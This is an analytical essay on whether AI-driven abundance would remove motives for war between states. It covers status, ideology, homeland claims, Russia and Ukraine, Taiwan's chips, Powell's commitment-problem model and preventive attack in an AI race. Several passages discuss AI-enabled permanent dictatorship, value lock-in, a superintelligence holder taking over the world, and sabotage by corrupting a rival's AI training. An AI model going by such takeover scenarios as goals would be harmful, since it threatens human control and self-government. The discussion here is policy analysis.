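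In *Why Nations Fight by Richard Ned Lebow*, a mostly admiring review, Coker (2011) objects that a nuclear war might have no motive at all. In October 2010, a fault at an American air base in Wyoming cut off communication with fifty nuclear missiles for almost an hour. A war that began with such a fault would not result from anyone's wish for standing or wealth.

### States that get less recognition than they expect

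Many states want a higher rank and never fight for it, so we can't tell when the wish becomes dangerous by counting motives. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon thinks the danger comes from a status deficit, meaning that a state gets less recognition than its power would lead it to expect. He makes this argument in *Fighting for Status* (2017), which Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019) review in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*.

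Renshon measured recognition by looking at which countries sent diplomats to a state. Diplomats from highly ranked countries counted for more, much as Google ranks a web page higher when important pages link to it. He also used diplomatic ties to work out which peers each state was likely to compare itself with. States with a status deficit were more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and a deficit relative to these peers predicted conflict better than one relative to the whole world. Starting a conflict also raised a state's status, by almost as much as starting one and winning it.

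A state might seek recognition from one group by fighting a member of another. Jack Levy and Andrew Greve argue, for example, that Japan attacked China in 1894 largely to become a great power in the eyes of the Europeans. Germany's behavior before the First World War is less clear. It threatened war over Morocco, which it did not want to acquire, to make Britain and France take account of it. But in 1911–12 it gave up its naval race with Britain, which Levy points out could be seen as a great power declining to fight for status.

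The statistical evidence is weakest for major powers, the states that matter most here. Kathleen Powers, another of the reviewers, notes that in one test major powers with a status deficit were no more likely than others to start a military dispute. A different test, which compared major powers only with each other, did find a link, and she calls the results unstable. It is also uncertain whether embassies measure esteem. A country that starts wars may attract diplomats because other governments need to watch it, whether or not they respect it.

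In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), Renshon also ran an experiment to test whether fear of losing status affects people's decisions. Seventy-seven senior officials and military officers and 64 other adults began by writing about work. Some imagined losing status in front of their colleagues, some imagined gaining it, and the rest described a typical day. Each then played a game with $10 worth of soldiers and half of an island. They could stop and keep the value of their soldiers, or spend soldiers trying to capture the whole island for a $200 prize. Renshon set up the game so that continuing never paid.

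People who had written about losing status spent more on the hopeless campaign, but across the whole sample the difference could have been due to chance. The difference was clear only among people with little power at work, who wasted considerably more. Powerful people were largely unaffected. This is mildly reassuring about presidents and generals, though losing a few dollars in a laboratory is very different from losing face before the world.

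### When nobody knows who ranks first

William Wohlforth, another political scientist, links conflict over status to uncertainty about the ranking. As Dafoe and colleagues explain the theory, states know who should give way in a dispute when the hierarchy is clear. If two states each believe they rank higher, each expects the other to back down, and neither does. Wohlforth therefore expects more conflict over status when there are several great powers than when one is far ahead of the rest. The ranking can also be unclear because different states lead on different measures.

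Both problems affect the United States and China. China's economy is larger than America's when adjusted for local prices, but smaller at market exchange rates. Recognition can also lag far behind power. By Lebow's rough measure, which multiplies a country's output by its population, the United States became the strongest state in 1895, but other countries did not see it that way until the end of the First World War. By the same measure, China overtook the United States in the 1980s. Few people would accept that ranking, and Wohlforth worries about this kind of disagreement.

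Abundance would not make the ranking any clearer. Even in a world with a thousand times today's output, two states could each think the other should defer.

### Status or safety?

A high rank often makes a state safer, so a government that seems to want prestige may really want security. On July 24, 1914, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia, it would fall to second place among the powers and lose its prestige in the Balkans. Renshon concludes that Russian leaders saw the crisis as mostly about status. Levy and William Mulligan think the leaders feared that Russia would lose influence and that the balance of power would turn against it. They point out that Sazonov wrote little about honor in his report to the tsar the next day, and a lot about preventing Austrian dominance.

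Dafoe and colleagues think it is largely futile to argue about whether leaders want status for itself or for its uses. Even a ruinous war for honor doesn't prove that the motive was irrational, because a reputation for defending one's honor can deter later attacks. The motive is sometimes clearer, though. In 2018 President Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia could already destroy the United States after absorbing a first strike, so Barry O'Neill thinks the weapons' appeal was probably prestige.

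Cheap goods provide neither rank nor safety, so the desire for either could survive abundance. The difference between these motives matters more when choosing a remedy. Inspections and better defenses might calm a government that is afraid, but they would do little for one that feels slighted, which may want a summit or an equal say in writing the rules.

### Other ways to be first

States don't all have to seek rank by the same measure. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko draw on social identity theory, a psychological theory of how people gain self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Members of a low-ranking group may stop competing on the usual measure and choose one on which they do better. States can do the same through science, sport or space exploration. Larson and Shevchenko have used the idea to explain Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking", a shift from confrontation with the West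 to cooperation.

Lebow gives further examples in E-IR's *Why Nations Fight*: the European Union, Canada, Japan and Brazil all claim standing on grounds other than military strength. He also thinks starting a war now tends to lower a country's standing, as the invasion of Iraq did for the United States. If he is right, even a government that cared only about prestige would have reason to avoid war.

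This seems to contradict Renshon's finding that starting conflicts raises status. Both could be right, because Renshon's data reach back to the nineteenth century, when people admired conquest more than they do now. But governments may not have noticed the change. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, examines 88 uses of force since 1945 and concludes that the great powers have been among the last to learn that war no longer brings prestige. By his count, the United States has used force most often, followed by Russia.

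Having many measures of status can also cause trouble, and Wohlforth traces some conflicts to it. Two states can each be content to lead on a different measure if neither thinks its lead entitles it to the other's obedience. But if both treat their own strengths as proof that they rank first overall, more measures give them more to argue about. Wohlforth also points out that social identity theory has trouble predicting which strategy a state will choose, so an ambitious government may not take a peaceful route to status even when one exists.

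Peaceful achievements such as a Moon landing can win a ruler admiration, but they would not satisfy one who wants to dominate others, because that requires other people to give in. Drexler concedes that the desire to dominate would remain a problem under abundance.

### Is leading in AI a matter of prestige?

American leaders talk about AI as a contest for first place. The White House's July 2025 AI plan compared the contest to the space race. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else (quoted in Rendall et al.).

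Chinese leaders have put more emphasis on cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Li's proposal might be an attempt to gain status in another way, by winning respect from countries that fear being left out. But a country that is behind also has good reason to play down the race, so the speech is weak evidence of what China wants.

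Governments' actions may be a better guide to their motives than their speeches. A government that wants prestige has to show the world what it can do, while one that wants a military advantage may prefer to hide it. America's chip controls bring it little admiration, so they fit a concern for security better than a desire for prestige, although they also protect a lead that its president boasts about. Rendall and colleagues likewise treat the race mainly as a security problem. Prestige probably adds to the rivalry but isn't its main cause.

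The space race suggests that a contest for prestige can take the place of fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily to outdo each other, and in 1975 their crews met in orbit. Rockets had military uses, but landing on the Moon did not give the Americans power over the Soviet Union, so the Soviets could accept losing. A large lead in AI might bring that kind of power. The more useful AI becomes in war, the less its leading countries can treat the race as only a contest for prestige.

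A quarrel over rank between two great powers might not start with one attacking the other. By Lebow's count, rising powers and dominant ones have fought each other only twice since 1648, most recently in Korea in 1950. States seeking standing usually chose weaker opponents. But six of the nine wars that drew in most of the great powers began when a state expected a short war against a weaker one and misjudged who would defend it. A government that felt humiliated in the AI race might likewise start a conflict with a smaller country that refused to defer to it, and find that its main rival was willing to defend that country.

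## Would ideology and claims to a homeland survive abundance?

Governments also fight over how people should live and over land they believe belongs to their nation. Rulers can hold such beliefs no matter how cheap goods become, so abundance would have to make the beliefs less dangerous in some other way.

### Why rulers fear a rival creed

The political scientist John Owen counted more than 200 occasions since 1510 on which a state used force to change or preserve another country's ideology and institutions. Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, describes two fears behind this. Rulers worry that a rival ideology's success abroad will inspire its supporters at home to rebel, and revolutions tend to come in waves. They also expect governments that follow a rival ideology to be hostile. Replacing such a government with a friendly one seems to solve both problems, but the threat of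 being replaced frightens that government, so relations worsen long before any gain in safety.

These interventions cluster in three periods: 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 to the present. At other times, rulers with opposed beliefs often cooperated. Owen argues that ideology leads to force when elites disagree about the best form of government and some regimes are weak enough to fall, or a great-power war weakens them. *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (Haas 2021) similarly argues that the vulnerability of regimes and the nature of their differences help determine whether ideological enemies unite against a shared military threat.

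Abundance could reduce ideological conflict by making governments more secure. A government whose people are prosperous and satisfied has less to fear from foreign ideas. Stronger repression can also make a government more secure, so AI surveillance might make ideological wars rarer while making life worse for the people under it.

Much depends on which countries get rich first. Haas thinks Owen underrates the fears of the side that is losing an ideological contest. After 1860, Britain's reforming conservatism was plainly succeeding, yet the Russian tsars, who badly needed an alliance with republican France, resisted one for years because they feared French influence on their subjects. If AI enriched democracies well before autocracies, or the reverse, the governments left behind would have a similar fear. So would any government whose people had lost their jobs to AI but not yet received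 a share of the gains.

### Land that is not for sale

Some land matters to people mainly because they see it as part of their nation. The political scientist Nadav Shelef describes a test of this in Good Authority. He looked at new borders drawn between 1945 and 1996, leaving out those created by decolonization, and used translated news broadcasts to see how people spoke about the land on the other side. If leaders called a border an "amputation", for example, he counted the lost land as part of their homeland. War followed 19 percent of the borders that cut through a homeland and 7 percent of the others.

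A gap remained after Shelef allowed for the land's economic and strategic value, earlier conflict, and whether the same ethnic group lived across the border. Leaders who already want a war may talk more about the homeland, so the comparison can't fully separate cause from effect. But it suggests that dividing land can be dangerous even when the land produces little that anyone needs.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether money could buy out claims to a homeland. The study presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required a painful concession, such as giving up nearly all of the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to Israel. Some participants saw the same deal with a material benefit added, such as $1 billion a year for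 a century. Others saw a version in which the enemy also gave up something it held sacred.

About 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees rejected any trade over the issue in question, however great the benefit to their people. Adding a material benefit to a proposed concession made these participants angrier and more supportive of violence, but it had the opposite effect on people who opposed the concession without treating the issue as sacred. In one version for settlers, the added benefit was a life of "peace and prosperity", which is close to what abundance is expected to bring, and it backfired too.

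Symbolic concessions worked better. When Palestinians also gave up something sacred, the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support a violent response fell by about three-quarters. These were survey answers from groups at the center of one bitter conflict, and governments may be more pragmatic. Still, a later paper, *What Sustains Wars*, repeats the warning that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire.

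### Does politics make land indivisible?

Scholars disagree about how fixed these attachments are. Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* sets out the main positions. Ron Hassner thinks believers' convictions can make a sacred place impossible to share through negotiation. Monica Toft, who studies homelands, sees little practical difference between something that can't be divided and something that people have come to believe can't be. Stacie Goddard is more hopeful. In a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she lists Jerusalem, Northern Ireland, Kashmir and Taiwan among the places that seem indivisible, and argues that politics made them so and could have turned out differently.

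Like Hassner, Sosis is interested in belief, but he shares Goddard's optimism. A sacred land is often an idea without the clear boundaries of a shrine, so people can keep the idea whole while their government gives up some of the ground. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed that Gaza would be united with Israel forever, but Israel handed over Gaza's administration in 1993 and removed its settlers in 2005. The withdrawal didn't bring peace, but it showed that a government can abandon a claim it had declared permanent.

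States have settled many other claims. India and Bangladesh exchanged about 160 small enclaves under their 2015 Land Boundary Agreement. Charaniya uses that agreement in a survey experiment on how peaceful settlements affect Indian opinion. Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt after their 1979 treaty, and American aid to both countries made the deal easier to accept, but few Israelis considered the Sinai part of their homeland. In Northern Ireland, where many people did see the land as part of their homeland, the 1998 peace agreement relied on unionists and nationalists governing together instead of on payment. Ireland dropped its constitutional claim to the territory, and the British and Irish governments accepted that a majority there could later vote to join Ireland.

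People's idea of their homeland can also shrink. Shelef (2020), in *How Homelands Change*, finds that longer-lasting democracies are less likely to keep counting lost land as part of the homeland. *Uneven ground* reports an experiment in Serbia which found that people's attachment varied among the lost territories of Kosovo, Bosnia and Montenegro. Toft's point still matters, because a change that takes a generation would come too late if AI brought abundance within a decade.

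Abundance might remove a reason to compromise over territory. In *The Microfoundations of Territorial Disputes*, Tanaka argues from a Japanese survey experiment that citizens who put the economy first are more willing to compromise, while those who put their country's reputation first tend to refuse. People who no longer worried about the economy might give more weight to reputation.

### Why did Russia invade Ukraine?

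Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 combined several of these motives. In July 2021, President Putin published a long essay on the two countries' history. Its dominant claim, according to *Putin's article* (2021) by OSW, a Warsaw research institute, was that Ukrainians are an inseparable part of a "triune Russian nation". Three days before the invasion, Putin gave a speech in which he complained about the expansion of NATO, the American-led military alliance. CSIS's *Russia's War in Ukraine* notes that the speech centered on the more basic question of whether Ukrainian identity and statehood were legitimate.

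The political scientist John Mearsheimer believes that Russia acted mainly for its security. If Ukraine joined NATO, a powerful alliance would control flat land that invading armies had crossed to reach Russia. But Putin's opposition to Ukrainian membership doesn't show that security was his main motive, because a ruler who planned to conquer Ukraine would also want to keep it out of an alliance that would defend it. In *Plan Z*, Hughes (2023) therefore looked for evidence that would fit one explanation better than the other.

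Much of that evidence counts against Mearsheimer. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, recalled telling Putin privately that Ukraine would not join NATO for 30 years. Putin replied that Ukraine and Belarus should not be independent states. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Putin also rejected a deal in which Ukraine would have promised to stay out of NATO. Copies of Russian military orders show that the army meant to eliminate Ukraine's leadership. It planned to occupy Kyiv within 72 hours, though a threat to the capital might have been enough to win a promise of neutrality.

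Mearsheimer argues that Russia's 190,000 troops could never have conquered Ukraine, a country of more than 40 million people. They failed to conquer it, but American intelligence agencies had expected Kyiv to fall, and Putin had expected Ukrainian forces to give up quickly. Hughes accepts that a government worried about NATO might also have wanted to replace Ukraine's leaders. The evidence makes security less likely to have been the main motive, but it doesn't show what was.

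One possibility is the fear Owen describes, that a successful democracy among people so closely related to Russians might encourage Russians to want one too. Casier (2023), in *No Great Russia Without Greater Russia*, argues that the Kremlin sees identity and rank as inseparable, because it believes Russia can be a great power only if it extends beyond its present borders. Rivera (2024), in *Orthodoxy, Empire, and Security*, also puts identity first but adds a security motive that has little to do with NATO. Ukraine was getting stronger and had promised to take back Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014.

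Rivera also finds a material motive, because Putin regarded Ukraine's people and resources as crucial to keeping Russia a great power. AI could weaken this motive, because a state with enough robots would need fewer workers and soldiers. But it would not change a belief that Ukrainians are really Russians.

Russia lost much of its most valuable trade because of the war. Its pipeline gas fell from more than 40 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 to about 8 percent in 2023. Germany also abandoned plans to import gas through Nord Stream 2, a new $11 billion pipeline. We can't infer from these losses how much Putin was willing to give up, because he expected a quick victory and thought the West was weak. His decisions after the invasion failed are better evidence. In September 2022, with sanctions already in force, Russia announced that it was annexing four more Ukrainian provinces,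 though by then a retreat might have endangered his rule.

Gartzke, who considers the invasion of Ukraine an old-fashioned land grab, would expect a fully developed Russia to have cared less about territory. This is less certain given that Putin's stated interest was more in who Ukrainians are than in what their land produces. Prosperity might also have made most Russians reluctant to fight without changing the mind of Putin, who made the decision. Reportedly, only three of the officials at a televised meeting of Russia's Security Council shortly before the invasion knew what he was planning.

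### Taiwan without the chips

China's Communist government has claimed Taiwan since it took power in 1949, 38 years before the founding of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and again in 1958, when Taiwan had no chip industry to capture.

If every major country could make advanced chips, only the wish to own Taiwan's chip plants, or to keep a rival from using them, would disappear. China would still claim Taiwan as part of its nation, and the island would still lie across China's naval routes to the Pacific. Taiwan would also still be a Chinese-speaking democracy close to an autocracy, which could worry Beijing in the way Owen's theory predicts.

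Taiwan's chip industry gives China reasons both to attack and to hold back. An attack could wreck the plants, as Copeland pointed out, and the United States has more reason to defend an island that supplies its own AI companies. Many people call this protection Taiwan's "silicon shield". But if China were losing the AI race, it might still want to blockade the island or destroy the plants to slow the United States down.

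If the shield disappeared, an invasion could become more likely. Suppose Chinese leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 and put the harm from a war at 50, plus another 10 for lost chips. They think they would succeed 80 percent of the time if the United States stayed out and 20 percent of the time if it fought. They would then hold back as long as they thought American intervention was more than 33 percent likely. If they could get the chips elsewhere, the extra 10 would vanish, and that threshold would rise to 50 percent. The United States would also have less reason to intervene.

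Chip production has begun to spread beyond Taiwan. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. That September the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted America to make half of the chips it needs, and Taiwan's government rejected an even split. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that nobody gains too much power over AI. That would reduce the temptation to attack the plants, but it would also weaken one of Taiwan's protections against invasion. Taiwan's chip industry probably discourages an invasion more than it invites one, while making a blockade or a strike on the plants more tempting in a close AI race.

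M. Taylor Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial compromises, though Taiwan is not one of the 17. Chinese leaders were more likely to compromise when they faced rebellions or a crisis of legitimacy at home. If AI made the regime safer, it might fear foreign ideas less but also have less reason to compromise over Taiwan.

China has offered Taiwan a form of shared rule under "one country, two systems", but few Taiwanese could trust the offer after China's crackdown in Hong Kong, which had been promised the same system. The two sides have instead relied on vague language about Taiwan's status. This allows Beijing to keep its full claim while leaving the island alone, much as Sosis suggests people can do with sacred land. A Chinese leader who wanted to preserve that arrangement in a crisis would still have to explain it to the public. In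 a 2015 survey experiment, Quek and Johnston examined several ways Chinese leaders could make concessions easier, including citing the harm conflict would do to China's development. That argument would be less persuasive if China were already enormously rich.

### If AI could make one system permanent

Some writers think AI would make ideology more important, because whoever led in AI could set a society's values for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this danger value lock-in and list it among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring. They also warn that whoever controlled superintelligence might take over the world.

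Leopold Aschenbrenner explains in Situational Awareness how a dictatorship could become permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police who might disobey. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with obedient robots and use AI surveillance and lie detection to find anyone disloyal. Coups and popular revolts would then no longer threaten the regime. Aschenbrenner expects the same technology to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a country with nuclear weapons. He concludes that the United States and its allies must lead, partly because he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to remain free to correct their mistakes.

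Permanent rule would raise the stakes. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.1 percent, the average would be 1,000 years. Even to someone who values each future year 1 percent less than the one before, the regime's expected rule would be worth about 91 years of present rule instead of 33. If the losses from war stayed the same, the bargaining range would be a smaller share of what was at stake.

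The loss of patience might matter even more. During the Cold War, the United States could contain the Soviet Union and wait for it to change. Waiting makes less sense if a hostile regime will never weaken. But a regime that is permanent at home threatens other countries much less than one that can impose its system on them. Aschenbrenner's argument for winning the AI race depends mostly on the danger that China would impose its system abroad, and he concedes that a Chinese government with superintelligence might leave other countries alone.

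Abundance gives ideological rivals a reason to leave each other alone. A society with ample energy, goods and computing power could live by its own religion or politics without taking anything from its neighbors. Communist and liberal states in the past might have needed foreign land, markets or allies to survive, but a very rich state might need none of them. Each side could then get nearly everything it wanted for its own people, and war would put that at risk. Ideological conflicts have also ended without a winner. Haas notes that they can fade when regimes feel secure at home, even if their beliefs remain far apart.

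Abundance satisfies rulers who care mainly about how their own people live, but not people who believe that everyone must follow the true faith, or that no government anywhere may oppress its people. Wealth gives such people more means to act on their convictions. Some of these convictions are admirable. A rich democracy, for example, might find it harder to ignore mass cruelty abroad when it could send robots to stop it.

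Even two governments that wanted to be left alone would need to believe each other. Aschenbrenner thinks hopes for a treaty are fanciful, because either side could break it and race ahead to a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to use its own lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. The Chinese government could see that use of an American lead as the same danger he fears from China. This strengthens MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for agreeing to share power before either side can dictate terms.

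## Could rapid growth itself provoke a war?

Any agreement to share power would have to survive the years in which one side pulls ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts going back to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, have treated uneven growth as a cause of war. A state that expects to fall behind may start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Abundance gives a state more to lose by falling behind, and its rival may be unable to compensate it in time, so such a war could still happen even though the country that came second would be rich.

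### Why a richer future can make a state fight today

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell models two rivals who divide wealth in each period. Either can go to war instead, and the winner takes all the wealth from then on. Suppose there are two periods with wealth of 100 in each. A declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance later, and a war would cost it 30 now or 10 later.

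If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of 200, minus 30, which is 90. If it waits, the rising state can offer it all of today's 100. Later, the rising state will have no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting, which is 10 percent of 100, minus 10, which comes to zero. Peace can therefore bring the declining state 100, which is more than the 90 it expects from war, so it waits.

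Now suppose that later wealth will be 1,000. Fighting now is worth 60 percent of 1,100, minus 30, or 630. Peace is worth at most today's 100 plus 90 later, or 190. The declining state now prefers war, although only the amount of later wealth has changed. A deal would still be better for both. If war also cost the rising state 30, it could expect 410 from fighting, but it would keep 470 if it gave its rival 630. But the rising state has only 100 to give today, and the declining state won't believe a promise to pay the rest later, because by then the rising state will be strong enough to refuse.

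In this example, the declining state fights if

(0.6 − *q*) × *W* > 60,

where *q* is its later chance of winning and *W* is later wealth. The left side is what it loses by waiting. The 60 on the right consists of 40 from today's wealth that it couldn't expect to win by fighting, plus the 20 it saves because a later war is cheaper. If later wealth is 100, no fall in its chances is large enough to make it fight. If later wealth is 1,000, a fall from 60 percent to just under 54 percent is enough.

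In these sums, every unit of wealth is worth the same, which leaves out the caution Drexler's argument relies on. If the declining state instead has logarithmic utility, whether it fights depends on what it would have left after a defeat.

| Later wealth | Most that peace can bring | The state fights if defeat would leave it more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 10,090 | 323 |

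Tenfold growth makes even this cautious state more willing to fight. Thousandfold growth makes it less willing, as Drexler would expect, because peace would make it far richer than it is today and defeat might not. But abundance restrains a declining state only if it can count on a decent share of the later wealth, in this case about a tenth. If its later chance of winning were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, this state would fight even if defeat left it almost nothing.

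### How destructive must war be to keep the peace?

If war destroyed 90 percent of all present and future wealth, instead of imposing the fixed costs above, the declining state would again choose peace. With later wealth of 1,000, fighting now would be worth 66 to it, while waiting would bring 100 today and 10 later. In this version of the example, the state prefers to wait only if war would destroy more than about 82 percent of all wealth.

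The 82 percent figure assumes that the rising state will dictate terms later and keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. In his 2006 article, Powell also considers the case where those savings go to the declining state instead. War would then have to destroy only about 30 percent to keep the peace. Because the declining state's future bargaining position matters this much, an arrangement that gave it real influence over later terms could prevent a war today.

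Speed matters too. When war destroys a share *d* of all wealth and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, Powell's condition for war is

*Δ* × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *Δ* is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning from one period to the next. If its chance falls by 50 percentage points at once, it fights if war would destroy less than a third of everything. If the same fall takes fifty years, at one point a year, it fights only if war would destroy less than about 1 percent. The rising state can compensate it a little each year. Even a sudden swing from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify a war that destroyed half of everything, so by this rule no growth rate would make an all-out nuclear war worthwhile.

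Powell doubts that such large shifts in power are common. A state that sees its rival growing can spend more on weapons, which offsets part of the change. The strongest statistical evidence for his mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power adopt rules that make their policies harder to undo. He concedes that one can infer little from this evidence about places without strong institutions, where the cause of a sudden shift is much less clear. Rapid progress in AI could be one cause, because it might raise one country's power faster than another could rearm.

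### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, whose earlier study defined explosive growth, explains how a country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. His argument relies on superexponential growth, which widens an early lead. He illustrates it with the formula

*Y* = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *k* × *Y*<sub>0</sub> × *t*),

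where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Suppose that one group of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and the rest have 40 percent, and that the two groups neither trade nor share technology.

| Growth of the leading group | Growth of the rest | Leading group's share of world output |
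|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

If each side's chance of winning a war matched its share of output, the slower-growing side's chance would fall from 40 to 14 percent while the leaders' output grew tenfold. If that happened within a single period of Powell's model, the slower-growing side would have reason to fight any war that destroyed less than about a fifth of everything.

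One of several objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the formula should apply to whole trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded freely with one another but not with it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, which Davidson thinks is possible. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

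No country is self-sufficient either. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover everything known to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its own output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. A government might accept that temporary loss for lasting dominance, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

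He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which helped Japan and then China grow faster than the United States. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques that American companies had developed. American companies would also earn more from their AI by using it with foreign factories, workers and materials than by keeping it at home. For example, it might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more robots there. American companies would compete for such business, so their government would have to block many profitable sales to keep the technology at home.

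Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the resources in space.

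Members of such a bloc might hesitate for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together. That would reassure its members but give countries outside it even more reason to fear what it might do with its power.

Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In Powell's model, the leader's peaceful growth wouldn't remove this danger, because the declining state responds to what the leader will be able to do later. Trying to stop technology from spreading might be especially dangerous, because it would widen the gap and give other countries an early warning that the leader meant to leave them behind.

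### Who would attack, and when?

In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways the race for AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found an attack relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

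Powell's model suggests a reason why the leader would be the more likely attacker. A country that alone has AGI is at the height of its power, and if it expects others to catch up, it is the declining state. It may also have new weapons that make an attack easier. By contrast, a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival over a technology that might not work. The spread of technology therefore gives the countries behind less to fear in the long run, but it also gives the leader a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

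Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that the later RAND paper found preventive attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because persuading leaders that AI will change the world may also give them a reason to attack.

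The case for abundance faces the same dilemma, because Drexler's argument depends on leaders expecting the expansion. A leader who expects enormous growth and thinks the first country to achieve it will keep most of the gains has a stronger motive for war than one who expects neither. Proponents therefore have to convince leaders both that the gains will be large and that their own country will get some of them.

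The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang are much more worried than Burdette and Demelash. As Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, improve its cyberattacks and speed up its weapons research. Eventually even nuclear-armed rivals might be unable to resist that country. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by secretly corrupting the AI's training and, if necessary, by striking its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of sabotage will stop any country from trying to race ahead, much as fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attack.

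A RAND researcher's reply, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible. It says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their spies are also unlikely to learn enough about the other side's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. If so, the threat would do little to slow AI down, but trying to carry it out could still lead to a war.

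The risk of war also depends on what China believes about AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American research institute IAPS, argues that China will watch American AI closely and that American companies probably couldn't keep their technical progress secret. But it adds that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shares that doubt, it might see American progress and not feel threatened.

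Governments would also have less reason to attack if nuclear deterrence survived superintelligence. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon disputes this in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarize his view, rivals could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A lagging country would then be poorer than the leader but still able to prevent its own conquest. However, a government that mistakenly believed deterrence was failing might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

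Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other to stop its AI program. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the program, and it is hard to imagine starting a war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they say this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. That kind of escalation seems more plausible than a planned attack on data centers, because each government could tell itself that it was only responding to the other.

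Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country has reason to race if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and states put their own survival first. Under the same assumptions, its rivals have reason to use force before they lose. A government that races for this reason therefore can't consistently expect its rivals to let it win peacefully.

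### Can the leader share its gains?

The danger arises because the rising state can't pay its rival enough today, and Powell notes that access to capital markets or help from third parties would ease the problem. In the example with later wealth of 1,000, the rising state can already offer 190, so it would need to borrow 440, more than four times today's wealth, to make its rival willing to wait. Borrowing from the rival would not work, because the rival would have no more reason to trust a promise of repayment than any other promise. Other countries might lend part of the money, but they too would have to believe that a much stronger state would pay them back.

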